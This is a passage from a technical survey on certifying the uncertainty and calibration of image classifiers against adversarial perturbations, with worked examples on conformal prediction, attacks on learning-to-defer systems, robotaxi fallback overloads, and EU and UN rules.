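Better networks are now available than the ones Däubener and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues report a certified accuracy at radius 0.75 of 32.4% for training with noise alone and 48.2% for CAT-RS, a 2023 method. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 41.12% at the same radius for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and 48.19% for a denoiser followed by BEiT-L, a large vision transformer.

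These figures cover only the label, since neither paper measured R_CC. The earlier results suggest that how much is lost by also certifying uncertainty depends on the training. Networks that had learned to give noisy images consistent labels lost little, and BEiT-L with a denoiser resembles the transformer that lost half a percentage point at radius 0.6. CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently during training, so its R_CC is harder to predict.

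## Guarantees across many predictions: calibration and prediction sets

A certified radius for uncertainty guarantees that an attack within that radius cannot push the uncertainty of one prediction past a threshold, but it does not guarantee that the original uncertainty was right. Suppose a model gives every image a confidence of 0.90 but classifies only 60% of them correctly, and a certificate keeps each confidence above 0.85 under attack. An operator who accepts predictions above 0.80 accepts all of them and is wrong 40% of the time, even though every certificate holds. Checking whether confidence is reliable requires comparing it with accuracy over many predictions.

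An attacker can also target the match between confidence and accuracy. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that prices loans by a model's confidence. The lender suffers unexpected defaults if the model understates risk and loses customers if the model overstates it. Operators of safety-critical systems also monitor how well confidence matches accuracy, so an attacker who distorts the match could get a system shut down.

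### Two measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.80. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. To estimate it, one sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and computes

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

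where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m.

The Brier score needs no bins. Let z be a prediction's confidence, and let c be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Emde and colleagues use the version that averages (c − z)², which is zero only if the model is fully confident when right and has no confidence when wrong.

Neither measure replaces accuracy. A ten-class model that always returns the same class with a confidence of 0.10 is right on 10% of a balanced test set, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.90 has the same ECE and Brier score.

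### The worst case over a group of predictions

Emde and colleagues ask how bad these measures can become if an attacker perturbs every input by up to R. They use a smoothed classifier with two certificates for each input. One guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within R, and the other bounds the confidence within an interval. They exclude inputs whose label they cannot certify at R, so the results cover fewer inputs as R grows.

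The worst Brier score has a closed form. Because the labels are fixed, the attacker cannot change which predictions are correct, and each term (c − z)² depends on a single confidence. The attacker does most damage by pushing the confidence of every correct prediction to the bottom of its interval and that of every wrong prediction to the top. Two predictions show the calculation:

| Prediction | Confidence | Certified interval | (c − z)² before | (c − z)² at worst |
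|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.360 | 0.563 |
| Average | | | 0.185 | 0.305 |

No attack within R can raise the Brier score of this pair above 0.305. The true worst case may be lower, since the attacker might not be able to reach the ends of the intervals.

The same confidences do not maximise the ECE. With ten bins of width 0.1, the two predictions start in different bins, and the ECE is (0.10 + 0.60)/2 = 0.35. At the ends of the intervals, 0.78 and 0.75, they share a bin with accuracy 0.5 and average confidence 0.765. The ECE falls to 0.265 because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. The attacker can raise the ECE to (0.20 + 0.75)/2 = 0.475 by lowering the correct prediction's confidence only to 0.80, which is in the next bin.

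Finding the worst ECE therefore means choosing a bin for every prediction as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable a_{n,m} is 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and z_{n,m} is the confidence that it would have there. The program maximises

(1/N) Σ_m |Σ_n a_{n,m} (c_n − z_{n,m})|

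under the conditions that each prediction goes into exactly one bin and that its confidence lies both in that bin and in its certified interval.

Checking every assignment is impossible because 2,000 predictions with only two reachable bins each allow 2^2000 assignments. Emde and colleagues instead use ADMM, an algorithm that improves one group of variables at a time. It finishes within minutes but is not guaranteed to find the maximum on a problem like this one.

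Emde and colleagues call the result the approximate certified calibration error. The intervals allow this value, but the true maximum may be higher, so it is not a proven upper bound. A weaker search makes a model look safer. When they replaced ADMM with gradient ascent on a smooth version of the ECE, the largest errors they found were up to about 0.2 lower.

The ECE has a proven upper bound, although it is often loose. Cancellation within a bin can only reduce the ECE, so the ECE never exceeds the average of the largest possible gaps |c − z|. In the example, that average is (0.22 + 0.75)/2 = 0.485, close to the true worst case of 0.475. But for a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.80, the average gap is 0.32 even with no attack, while the ECE is zero.

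### Training for certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also developed adversarial calibration training, which, unlike ordinary adversarial training, looks for perturbations that make the model badly calibrated. One version searches for the worst Brier score and the other for the worst ECE. They used both to fine-tune smoothed classifiers already trained adversarially.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for models within three percentage points of the best certified accuracy at each radius. The fine-tuned figures come from whichever version did better.

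| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, before | Worst ECE found, fine-tuned | Certified Brier score, before | Certified Brier score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 0.289 | 0.194 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 0.363 | 0.249 |

Fine-tuning helps at the larger radii, but the calibration error there remains high. An ECE of 47% means that confidence and accuracy could differ by 47 percentage points on average, which makes the confidence almost meaningless. Confidence has much value only at the smallest radius. Fine-tuning also benefited from trying 16 hyperparameter settings for each starting model, although Emde and colleagues report that more fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training did not match it. On ImageNet, the effect was only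 1–2%.

On ImageNet, models smoothed with little noise had lower (better) certified Brier scores at small radii than models smoothed with strong noise. But by a radius of 0.25, the low-noise models' scores had roughly doubled, while the strong-noise models' scores had risen by less than 50%.

### A calibration bound for medical images

Smoothing requires many runs of the network for each image and usually a network trained on noisy images. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, aim for a bound that works on any trained network without either. For each confidence bin k, they bound the gap between accuracy and average confidence under perturbations of ℓ2 size up to R by a sum of three terms:

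gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + √(ln(2/0.05) / (2m)) + L_k R.

The second term accounts for sampling error in a bin of m images. The third accounts for the change in confidence under perturbation, where L_k is the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the bin. For a bin of 100 images with an accuracy of 0.80, an average confidence of 0.85, L_k = 1.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.15 ≈ 0.34. The calculation leaves out images too close to the edge of a bin, because a perturbation could move them out of it.

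Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 collections of medical images, using three vision transformers and a ResNet-18, under random noise and four attacks at R = 0.1. On the eight collections whose test images resemble the calibration images, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the bins. Two simpler methods, which measure calibration on perturbed images and use the result as the bound, mostly reached 30% to 50%. Results were much worse on three collections of organ scans whose test images differ from the calibration images, where the bound held for 23% to 57% of the bins with ResNet-18.

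The bound fails in up to a tenth of the bins on familiar data, so it is not a proof. One cause is that L_k comes from the gradient of the confidence at each image, which gives the slope at that point rather than the steepest slope within distance R. A network's confidence is often flat where it is high and steep nearby. Take a two-class model whose confidence in A is 1/(1 + exp(−100t)) at distance t from the boundary. At t = 0.08 the confidence is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.03, so the bound allows a change of 0.003 for R = 0.1. But a perturbation of size 0.1 can cross the boundary, and the model then returns B with a confidence of 0.88.

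The second term has a related weakness. It accounts only for sampling error, but an attacker who changes labels can lower a bin's accuracy by any amount. A sound version would need a true Lipschitz constant and would apply only to images whose label is certified at R.

The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller transformers on familiar data, they differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

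### Prediction sets

The number of labels a model returns can also indicate its uncertainty. Conformal prediction, developed by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, turns any classifier into one that returns a set of labels, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. It requires a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training. Each calibration image gets a score that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability, for example one minus that probability. With 999 calibration images, the threshold q is the 900th smallest score. For a new image, each possible label is scored the same way, and the set contains every label whose score is at most q. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it is at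 most q with a probability of at least 90%.

Suppose q = 0.76, so that the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.24. The output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) gives the set {A}, and the output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) gives {A, B, C}. An attack that raises uncertainty by moving the first output to the second therefore expands the set from {A} to all three labels. The set still contains the true label, so an operator who checks only coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, will not notice the attack.

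A system can use set size to decide when to abstain, by acting only on sets with one label. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this rule for two classes. An empty set means that neither label fits, and a set with both labels means that the model cannot tell them apart. The system rejects the input in both cases. The error rate among accepted answers differs from the nominal rate. For example, if coverage is 95%, no sets are empty and 20% of inputs get both labels, all errors fall on the other 80%, so the error rate there is 0.05/0.80, or about 6%.

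The coverage guarantee is also an average over all inputs. As *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) points out, some groups may get more coverage than promised and others less.

### Attacks on the size of the set

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack called OPSA that makes the sets as large as possible. It maximises a smoothed count of the labels that the model scores above the true one,

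Σ_k sigmoid((f_k − f_y) / T),

where f_k is the score of label k, f_y is the score of the true label and T sets how sharp the count is. The attacker needs the true label and full access to the network, but not the threshold q or the coverage level.

They tested it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on networks adversarially trained in different ways. The table shows the average number of labels per prediction set at about 90% coverage.

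| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 4.15 | 4.50 | 32.93 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 | 8.81 | 32.30 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 | 8.65 | 35.38 |
| Training on OPSA attacks | 1.24 | 3.11 | 8.41 | 32.07 |

Even the best defence produced prediction sets of about three labels when there were ten classes and 32 when there were a hundred. Standard adversarial training seems stable only because its sets were already large on clean images.

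Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. This keeps coverage near 90% but loosens the threshold q, so the table's results reflect both the attack on each image and the looser threshold. OPSA is not much stronger than an ordinary label attack. Against TRADES on CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent on the label gave sets of 3.96 labels, compared with 4.02 for OPSA. Against the network trained on OPSA, projected gradient descent gave slightly larger sets than OPSA did.

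*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) likewise found that TRADES and MART raise accuracy under attack but often enlarge the prediction sets. Sournac and colleagues' uncertainty rankings for TRADES followed the same pattern.

### Coverage under attack

Most work on robust conformal prediction defends against attackers who try to remove the true label from the prediction set, rather than those who try to raise uncertainty. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) formally requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contain the true label for every perturbed version of the input within distance r.

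The usual method enlarges the prediction set by computing each label's best possible score within r of the received input and including the label if that score passes the threshold. The original image lies within r of that input, so the enlarged set contains every label in the original image's ordinary set.

Suppose the output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) is an average over noisy copies with σ = 0.5, and the threshold is still 0.24. For r = 0.25, the half-space bound on B's average on the original image is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.20) + 0.5) = 0.37, so the robust set must include B. C's average could have been at most 0.22, so C is excluded. The robust set is {A, B} even if nobody attacked the image.

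The first method of this kind, by Gendler and colleagues, estimated the averages from samples without allowing for sampling error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) corrected this, but the sets became too large to be useful, often containing every label. The paper's new methods reduced set sizes relative to the corrected version by factors of up to 4.36 on CIFAR-10, 5.46 on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 on ImageNet.

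Later methods reduced the number of noisy copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski count the share of copies on which a label's score passes a cutoff, instead of averaging the scores. If the ordinary set requires a share of 60%, the robust set for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 requires only Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − 0.5) ≈ 40%. The same calculation applies to every image and label. About 150 copies were enough on CIFAR-10, where the previous best method needed 2,000 or more.

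Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise only once to each calibration and test image, then run ordinary conformal prediction. By the half-space argument, an attack of size r can reduce coverage from its nominal level, 1 − α′, to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ). The operator therefore sets the nominal level high enough to absorb the loss. With σ = 0.5, a 90% guarantee requires a nominal level of 96.3% for r = 0.25, 98.9% for r = 0.5 and 99.95% for r = 1.0. The 99.95% level needs nearly 2,000 calibration images.

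The single-copy method produces sets about as large as those of the earlier method with 64 to 128 copies. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a large vision transformer, it took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for 128 copies. However, its guarantee is weaker. The earlier methods ensure that any label in the original image's ordinary set stays in the robust set after an attack, whereas the single-copy method guarantees coverage only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break this guarantee. The size of the set for a given image also varies more from one run to the next.

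Other methods bound the scores without adding noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses neural-network verifiers, which extends the guarantee to regression and to norms other than ℓ2. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) trains networks whose outputs cannot change faster than the input, so bounding each score takes only a subtraction. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, its prediction sets averaged 111 labels and took 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method that used 1,024 noisy copies of each image returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds.

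### Bounds on set size

None of these coverage guarantees limits the size of the set, and a set containing every label satisfies all of them. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski define the attacker's goal as reducing coverage, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* mentions attackers who try to enlarge the set only in its discussion of limitations.

The same calculations nevertheless give a bound on set size. Massena and colleagues point out that the ordinary set of an attacked image always lies inside the robust set of the original image. They use this to bound coverage, but it also means that an attack cannot make the ordinary set larger than that robust set. Their ImageNet average of 111 labels is therefore also a proven, though weak, upper bound on the average size of the ordinary sets for the same images under attacks of size 0.02.

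For a smoothed score, one can compute how far an attacker must move the input to add each label. The following derivation is independent of these papers. With a threshold t, a label whose average probability p is below t can enter the set only at a distance of at least

σ (Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(p)),

and a label above t can leave only at a distance of at least σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)). In the example with t = 0.24, the ordinary and robust sets compare as follows:

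| Event | Ordinary set | Robust set for r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Set on the clean image | {A} | {A, B} |
| B can enter at | 0.07 | Already in the set |
| C can enter at | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| A can leave at | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The ordinary set provably remains {A} under any perturbation smaller than 0.07, and this radius is the counterpart of R_CC for prediction sets. With the robust set, it is harder for an attacker to remove A but easier to add other labels, because protecting coverage up to r adds exactly r to the distance at which a label in the set can leave and subtracts exactly r from the distance at which a label outside it can enter. An operator who acts only on one-label sets may therefore be better off with the ordinary set.

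As with certified abstention, the same distances can show that an attack did not cause a withheld answer. If the received input has averages of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the ordinary set is {A, B}. Removing B from the set would take a perturbation of at least 0.29, and removing A would take at least 0.33. If the attacker can perturb the image by at most 0.25, the original image's set must also have contained both.

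Average set size can hide large differences between images. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a method that returns one label for half the images and every label for the rest with one that always returns 100 labels. On ImageNet, the first averages about 500 labels and the second 100, yet only the first is useful. They also report the share of sets with fewer than five labels, which matters more than the average to an operator who can act only on short lists.

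Another option is to fix the size of the prediction set in advance. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, return the k labels with the most votes and certify a radius within which a given label stays among them. With σ = 0.5 and votes of 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C, the radius for A is 0.47 when k = 1. When k = 2, an attacker has to lift both B and C above A to remove it from the set, so A must fall below half their combined vote, and the radius grows to 0.64. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 46.6% for one label, 57.8% for three and 62.8% for five.

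An attacker cannot enlarge a prediction set that always contains five labels, but the set's size gives no information about uncertainty because the model returns five labels for easy and hard images alike.

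## What the guarantees are worth in safety-critical use

A certificate against uncertainty-raising attacks is useful only if such attacks can do serious harm. The argument that they can has three premises:

1. Systems in driving, diagnosis and lending hand uncertain cases to a fallback, such as a person or an emergency stop.

2. The fallback has limited capacity or carries risks of its own.

3. An attacker can raise the system's uncertainty on many inputs at will.

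If all three premises hold, an attacker can disable the system without causing any wrong labels. Laboratory attacks support the third premise, although most of them need full knowledge of the network and direct access to its input. The other two depend on how organisations use their models.

### The fallback and its capacity

Handing uncertain cases to humans is common practice. Fillioux and colleagues note that in healthcare, confidence as well as accuracy drives what happens next. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists healthcare triage, content moderation and financial decisions as areas where a model can pass difficult cases to human experts. Robotaxi companies around the world rely on remote staff to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

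The remote teams are small. Libero's *Robotaxi nel caos* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch investigation, reports that Waymo had about 70 remote operators for 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. If each question took two minutes to answer, the team could handle 35 a minute, enough for each car to ask one about every 86 minutes. The operators also make mistakes. One wrongly allowed a robotaxi to pass a school bus that was picking up children.

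Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The delayed answers added to the congestion.

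GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times when traffic lights went out, and that crews had to remove about 60 of the cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service after the mayor demanded it.

Nobody attacked the cars, and the queue for remote help may not explain every stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the operators. But the event shows how the harm arises, because one cause made many cars unsure at once and the operators could not keep up. Stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, as a comment from Stanford CIS observes, so individually cautious stops together caused gridlock.

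### Whether abstaining is the safe default

Laidlaw (2019) writes in *Playing it Safe* that in many safety-critical applications, abstaining on an adversarial example is less harmful than giving an incorrect output. This is usually true for a single input, but for a system under attack it depends on what the system does when it abstains.

A car on a motorway that withholds a prediction is still moving and has to do something. If it stops in its lane, it becomes an obstacle for traffic travelling at 120 km/h, which would often be more dangerous than misreading a speed limit of 100 as 120. Under the international rules for driverless vehicles that the United Nations adopted in June 2026, a vehicle whose user does not respond to a request to take over must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*). Commenting on the draft in April, the engineering society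 SAE noted that manufacturers did not have to report cases in which a car reached this condition in an unsafe place, or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The objection fails here because the fallback can itself cause a crash.

Suppose a hospital's model reads 10,000 scans a day and withholds its prediction on 1,000, which go to radiologists who can read 1,500 a day. An attacker who makes the model withhold 4,000 predictions adds 2,500 scans a day to the backlog, or 17,500 after a week. For each patient, a radiologist's reading is at least as safe as the model's. But only a quarter of the referred scans would have been referred without the attack, so a patient with a tumour that is hard to see waits behind people with easy scans. The hospital could shorten the queue by raising the uncertainty threshold, but then the system would accept predictions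 that it ought to withhold.

The objection is strongest at a credit desk. Withholding a decision causes delay and staff costs and may lose the lender a customer, but the lender can reverse most of the damage. The attacker may be an applicant whom the model would confidently reject and who would rather have a person decide.

The objection therefore concerns individual abstentions, but the harm often comes from many at once. The rejection loss of Chen and colleagues has the same limitation, because its penalty for rejecting an input depends on the size of the perturbation but not on how many other cases are already waiting.

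### Attacks on systems that choose an expert

Learning-to-defer systems do more than compare a score with a threshold. A component called the rejector scores the model and each available expert on every input, then sends the case to the one with the highest score. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked the rejector with small input perturbations. They describe attackers who want to overload an expert and others who want to profit. For example, a partner could steer more cases to a specialist who earns a fee for each one.

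The main test used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own categories, and one had only a few categories. The attack changed only which agent received the image, not the agents' answers. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Attack | Ordinary rejector | Rejector trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Send the image to any unsuitable agent | 17.2% | 49.8% |
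| Send the image to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send the image to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send the image to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Handing a case to an expert is no safeguard if the attacker can choose the expert. Robust training lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.8 percentage points but recovered most of the accuracy lost under attack. Montreuil and colleagues measured accuracy, not workload, so their experiment does not show how easily an attacker could overload one expert with cases.

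They also prove guarantees for their training method, roughly that a rejector that does well on the training objective also does well on the cost of deferral under attack. These guarantees do not give a radius for a particular input, and a stronger attack could lower the figures in the table.

Randomized smoothing could supply the radius, although the paper does not apply it this way. A rejector is a classifier whose classes are the agents, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to it unchanged. If the rejector sends 70% of the noisy copies to the model and 20% to the most frequently chosen expert, then with σ = 0.5 no perturbation smaller than 0.34 can make the smoothed rejector send the case to an expert instead. The same vote shares gave an R_CC of 0.34, with "uncertain" in place of the expert.

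### Getting a monitored model withdrawn

An attacker may be able to deny service without causing any abstentions. Emde and colleagues describe a denial-of-service attack that targets the monitoring around a model. Operators of safety-critical systems regularly check accuracy and calibration, and may withdraw the model for investigation if either looks abnormal. Defences against label attacks protect accuracy but not calibration.

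Emde and colleagues tested attacks that changed each input value by at most 2/255. The strongest lowered the probability of the true class without changing any predicted label, and raised the calibration error of an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet from 3.70% to 47.23%.

That result assumes the attacker alters every image. If the operator withdraws the model when the error reaches 10%, and the error on mixed traffic is at most roughly the weighted average of the two figures, the attacker has to alter at least about 15% of the monitored images. The operator also needs the true labels to compute the error. A lender, for example, may not learn for months which customers default, so the attack would take effect slowly.

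R_CC does not protect against this attack, because confidence can fall from 0.95 to just above the acceptance threshold without the model withholding any predictions. The calibration certificates of Emde and colleagues address it directly, but only for very small perturbations. At a radius of 0.50, their fine-tuned models could reach a calibration error of 41%, which would set off almost any alarm.

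### A cap on the referrals an attacker can cause

Where the danger is a flood of referrals, R_CC gives an operator a number to plan with. Let s be the share of ordinary inputs on which the smoothed classifier returns a class with an R_CC of at least r. No perturbation smaller than r can make the system withhold those predictions. Out of N inputs, an attacker with that budget can therefore cause at most

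(1 − s) × N

withheld predictions. If 60% of the 10,000 daily scans are certified at r, at most 4,000 go to the radiologists. This ceiling includes the 1,000 that the system withholds anyway, so the attacker can add no more than 3,000. Without a certificate, the only ceiling is 10,000.

The same formula gives the certified share that an operator needs. If radiologists can read 1,500 scans a day, the share must be at least 85% for them to keep up under any attack of this size. A 60% share does not rule out the backlog in the hospital example.

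Current networks fall short of 85% at useful radii. Däubener and colleagues' best R_CC result on ImageNet at a radius of 0.6 was a certified accuracy of 55.1%, so at most 44.9% of inputs could be referred under attack. The true cap is slightly lower, because certified accuracy excludes certified wrong predictions, which an attacker cannot turn into referrals either. A real attack would probably cause fewer referrals than the cap allows, since the certificate assumes the worst possible network with the same votes.

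How much the cap helps also depends on which inputs the attacker can alter. An attacker who controls one scanner that produces 1,000 typical scans a day can cause about 400 referrals at most. One who can alter any 1,000 scans could pick uncertified ones and cause 1,000 referrals, so the certificate would not reduce the damage.

Three details can make the cap too low:

- **The share is an estimate.** If the operator measured 60% on 1,000 test scans, the true figure could easily be three points lower, which raises the cap to 4,300. Errors in the certificates themselves matter much less. At 0.1% per input, about six of the 6,000 certificates would be false.

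- **The deployed system also works from samples.** Near the edge of the certified ball, a sampling test may fail to name a winner, so the operator should count only inputs on which the class keeps a clear lead up to r.

- **The inputs may change.** A new scanner or a different group of patients can lower the share. Each certificate would still be valid for its own image, but fewer images would have one.

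### What a small ℓ2 ball leaves out

The radii are small in everyday terms. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 spread evenly across them changes each by 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level. An attacker could instead change about one value in nine by a full level, which would survive saving the image as an ordinary file.

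Most physical changes are far larger:

| Change to the image | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Even change of a third of a brightness level | 0.5 |
| Every value brighter by 5 levels out of 255 | 7.6 |
| A sticker on 1% of the picture that changes each value there by 0.5 | 19 |

A passing cloud or a sticker on a road sign can change an image by many times the certified radius. The dark traffic lights in San Francisco were also far outside any ball that current methods can certify, so R_CC would not have prevented the best-documented case of a fallback failing under load.

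An attacker who can write to the model's input, for example through compromised camera software or a hospital's image archive, could make the system fail at once by cruder means, such as deleting the image or replacing it with a black frame. A small perturbation is useful to them only if they want to stay hidden. The images then look normal, the predicted labels remain correct and the staff see only an unusual number of hard cases. The guarantee is therefore most valuable where an obvious attack would quickly be stopped and a hidden one could continue for weeks.

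For some kinds of data, it may be unclear what counts as a small change. A loan application might contain an income in euros, an age in years and a job category. The ℓ2 distance between two applications depends on how the lender scales each number, and Gaussian noise makes little sense for a category. The lender would have to decide which changes an applicant could realistically make before a certified radius meant anything.

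Computing time further limits the guarantee's use. Certifying an input takes about 100,000 runs, which is too slow for a car on the road, but the manufacturer can certify a test set in advance. The car still has to run the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee does not cover the base classifier. With 100 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames a second, this takes 3,000 runs a second for each camera. A hospital has hours to process a scan, so it can use far more runs.

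A certificate does not correct the score, so a model that is confidently wrong about a rare disease can still have a large R_CC.

### Spoofed certificates

The cap uses clean inputs that the operator tested beforehand, but a certificate computed during use describes the input that the system received, which an attacker may already have altered. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues exploit this by producing images that a smoothed classifier labels wrongly but with a large certified radius.

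The attack finds the parts of an image that most influence the network and matches them to the outlines of objects. It then alters only those parts, adjusting the change over many noisy copies so that the network assigns most of them to the wrong class. Vo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against three certified defences, using 100 correctly classified images for each model and noise level. The altered images looked natural, and their certified radii were often at least as large as those of the originals. The most resistant defence was a denoiser in front of a large vision transformer.

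These certificates are mathematically true. Vo and colleagues stress that the label stays the same within the stated radius of the altered image. The attacker moves the image far enough that the whole ball of that radius lies in the wrong class.

Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 0.5 for the correct class, and the altered image has a radius of 0.7 for a wrong class. The two balls cannot overlap because their classes differ, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least 1.2. If an operator correctly assumes that attackers cannot move an image by more than 0.7, the operator can still trust the certificate, because the original image would have received the same answer.

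The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the attack is small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of size 1.2 changes each value by less than one brightness level, so people would probably not notice it. A large radius on a received image is evidence only against small attacks, and operators should not treat it as evidence that the label is correct.

The same reasoning applies to withheld predictions. Certified abstention can show that a small attack did not cause a referral, but a larger attack could produce an "uncertain" answer with a large certified radius. Vo and colleagues did not test such an attack. In their targeted tests, they recorded abstentions as denial of service, separately from spoofed certificates.

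### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

It is unclear whether this covers an attack that raises uncertainty, since the label remains correct. A broader sentence in Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". This sentence is the better basis for including such attacks, because a confidence score is an output and frequent abstentions lower performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise discusses robustness in terms of unintended changes in model outputs. But Article 15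 does not mention uncertainty estimates. It requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, but not how often the systems withhold an answer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and halt it "in a safe state". The article warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but does not mention the risk that the system sends people more cases than they can handle. It sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and it does not specify how many cases overseers must be able to handle.

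Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some regulated products, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

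One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards may therefore determine in practice whether anyone has to test uncertainty scores under attack.

Cars and aircraft have their own laws, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. For driverless vehicles, the main new rules are those the UN adopted on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument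 that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

According to these accounts, the UN rules are based on the risk of the whole vehicle and set no separate requirement for its uncertainty estimates. A manufacturer could include R_CC results in its safety case as evidence that small digital attacks cannot trigger many emergency stops. The manufacturer would need other evidence to cover stickers, bad weather and power cuts.
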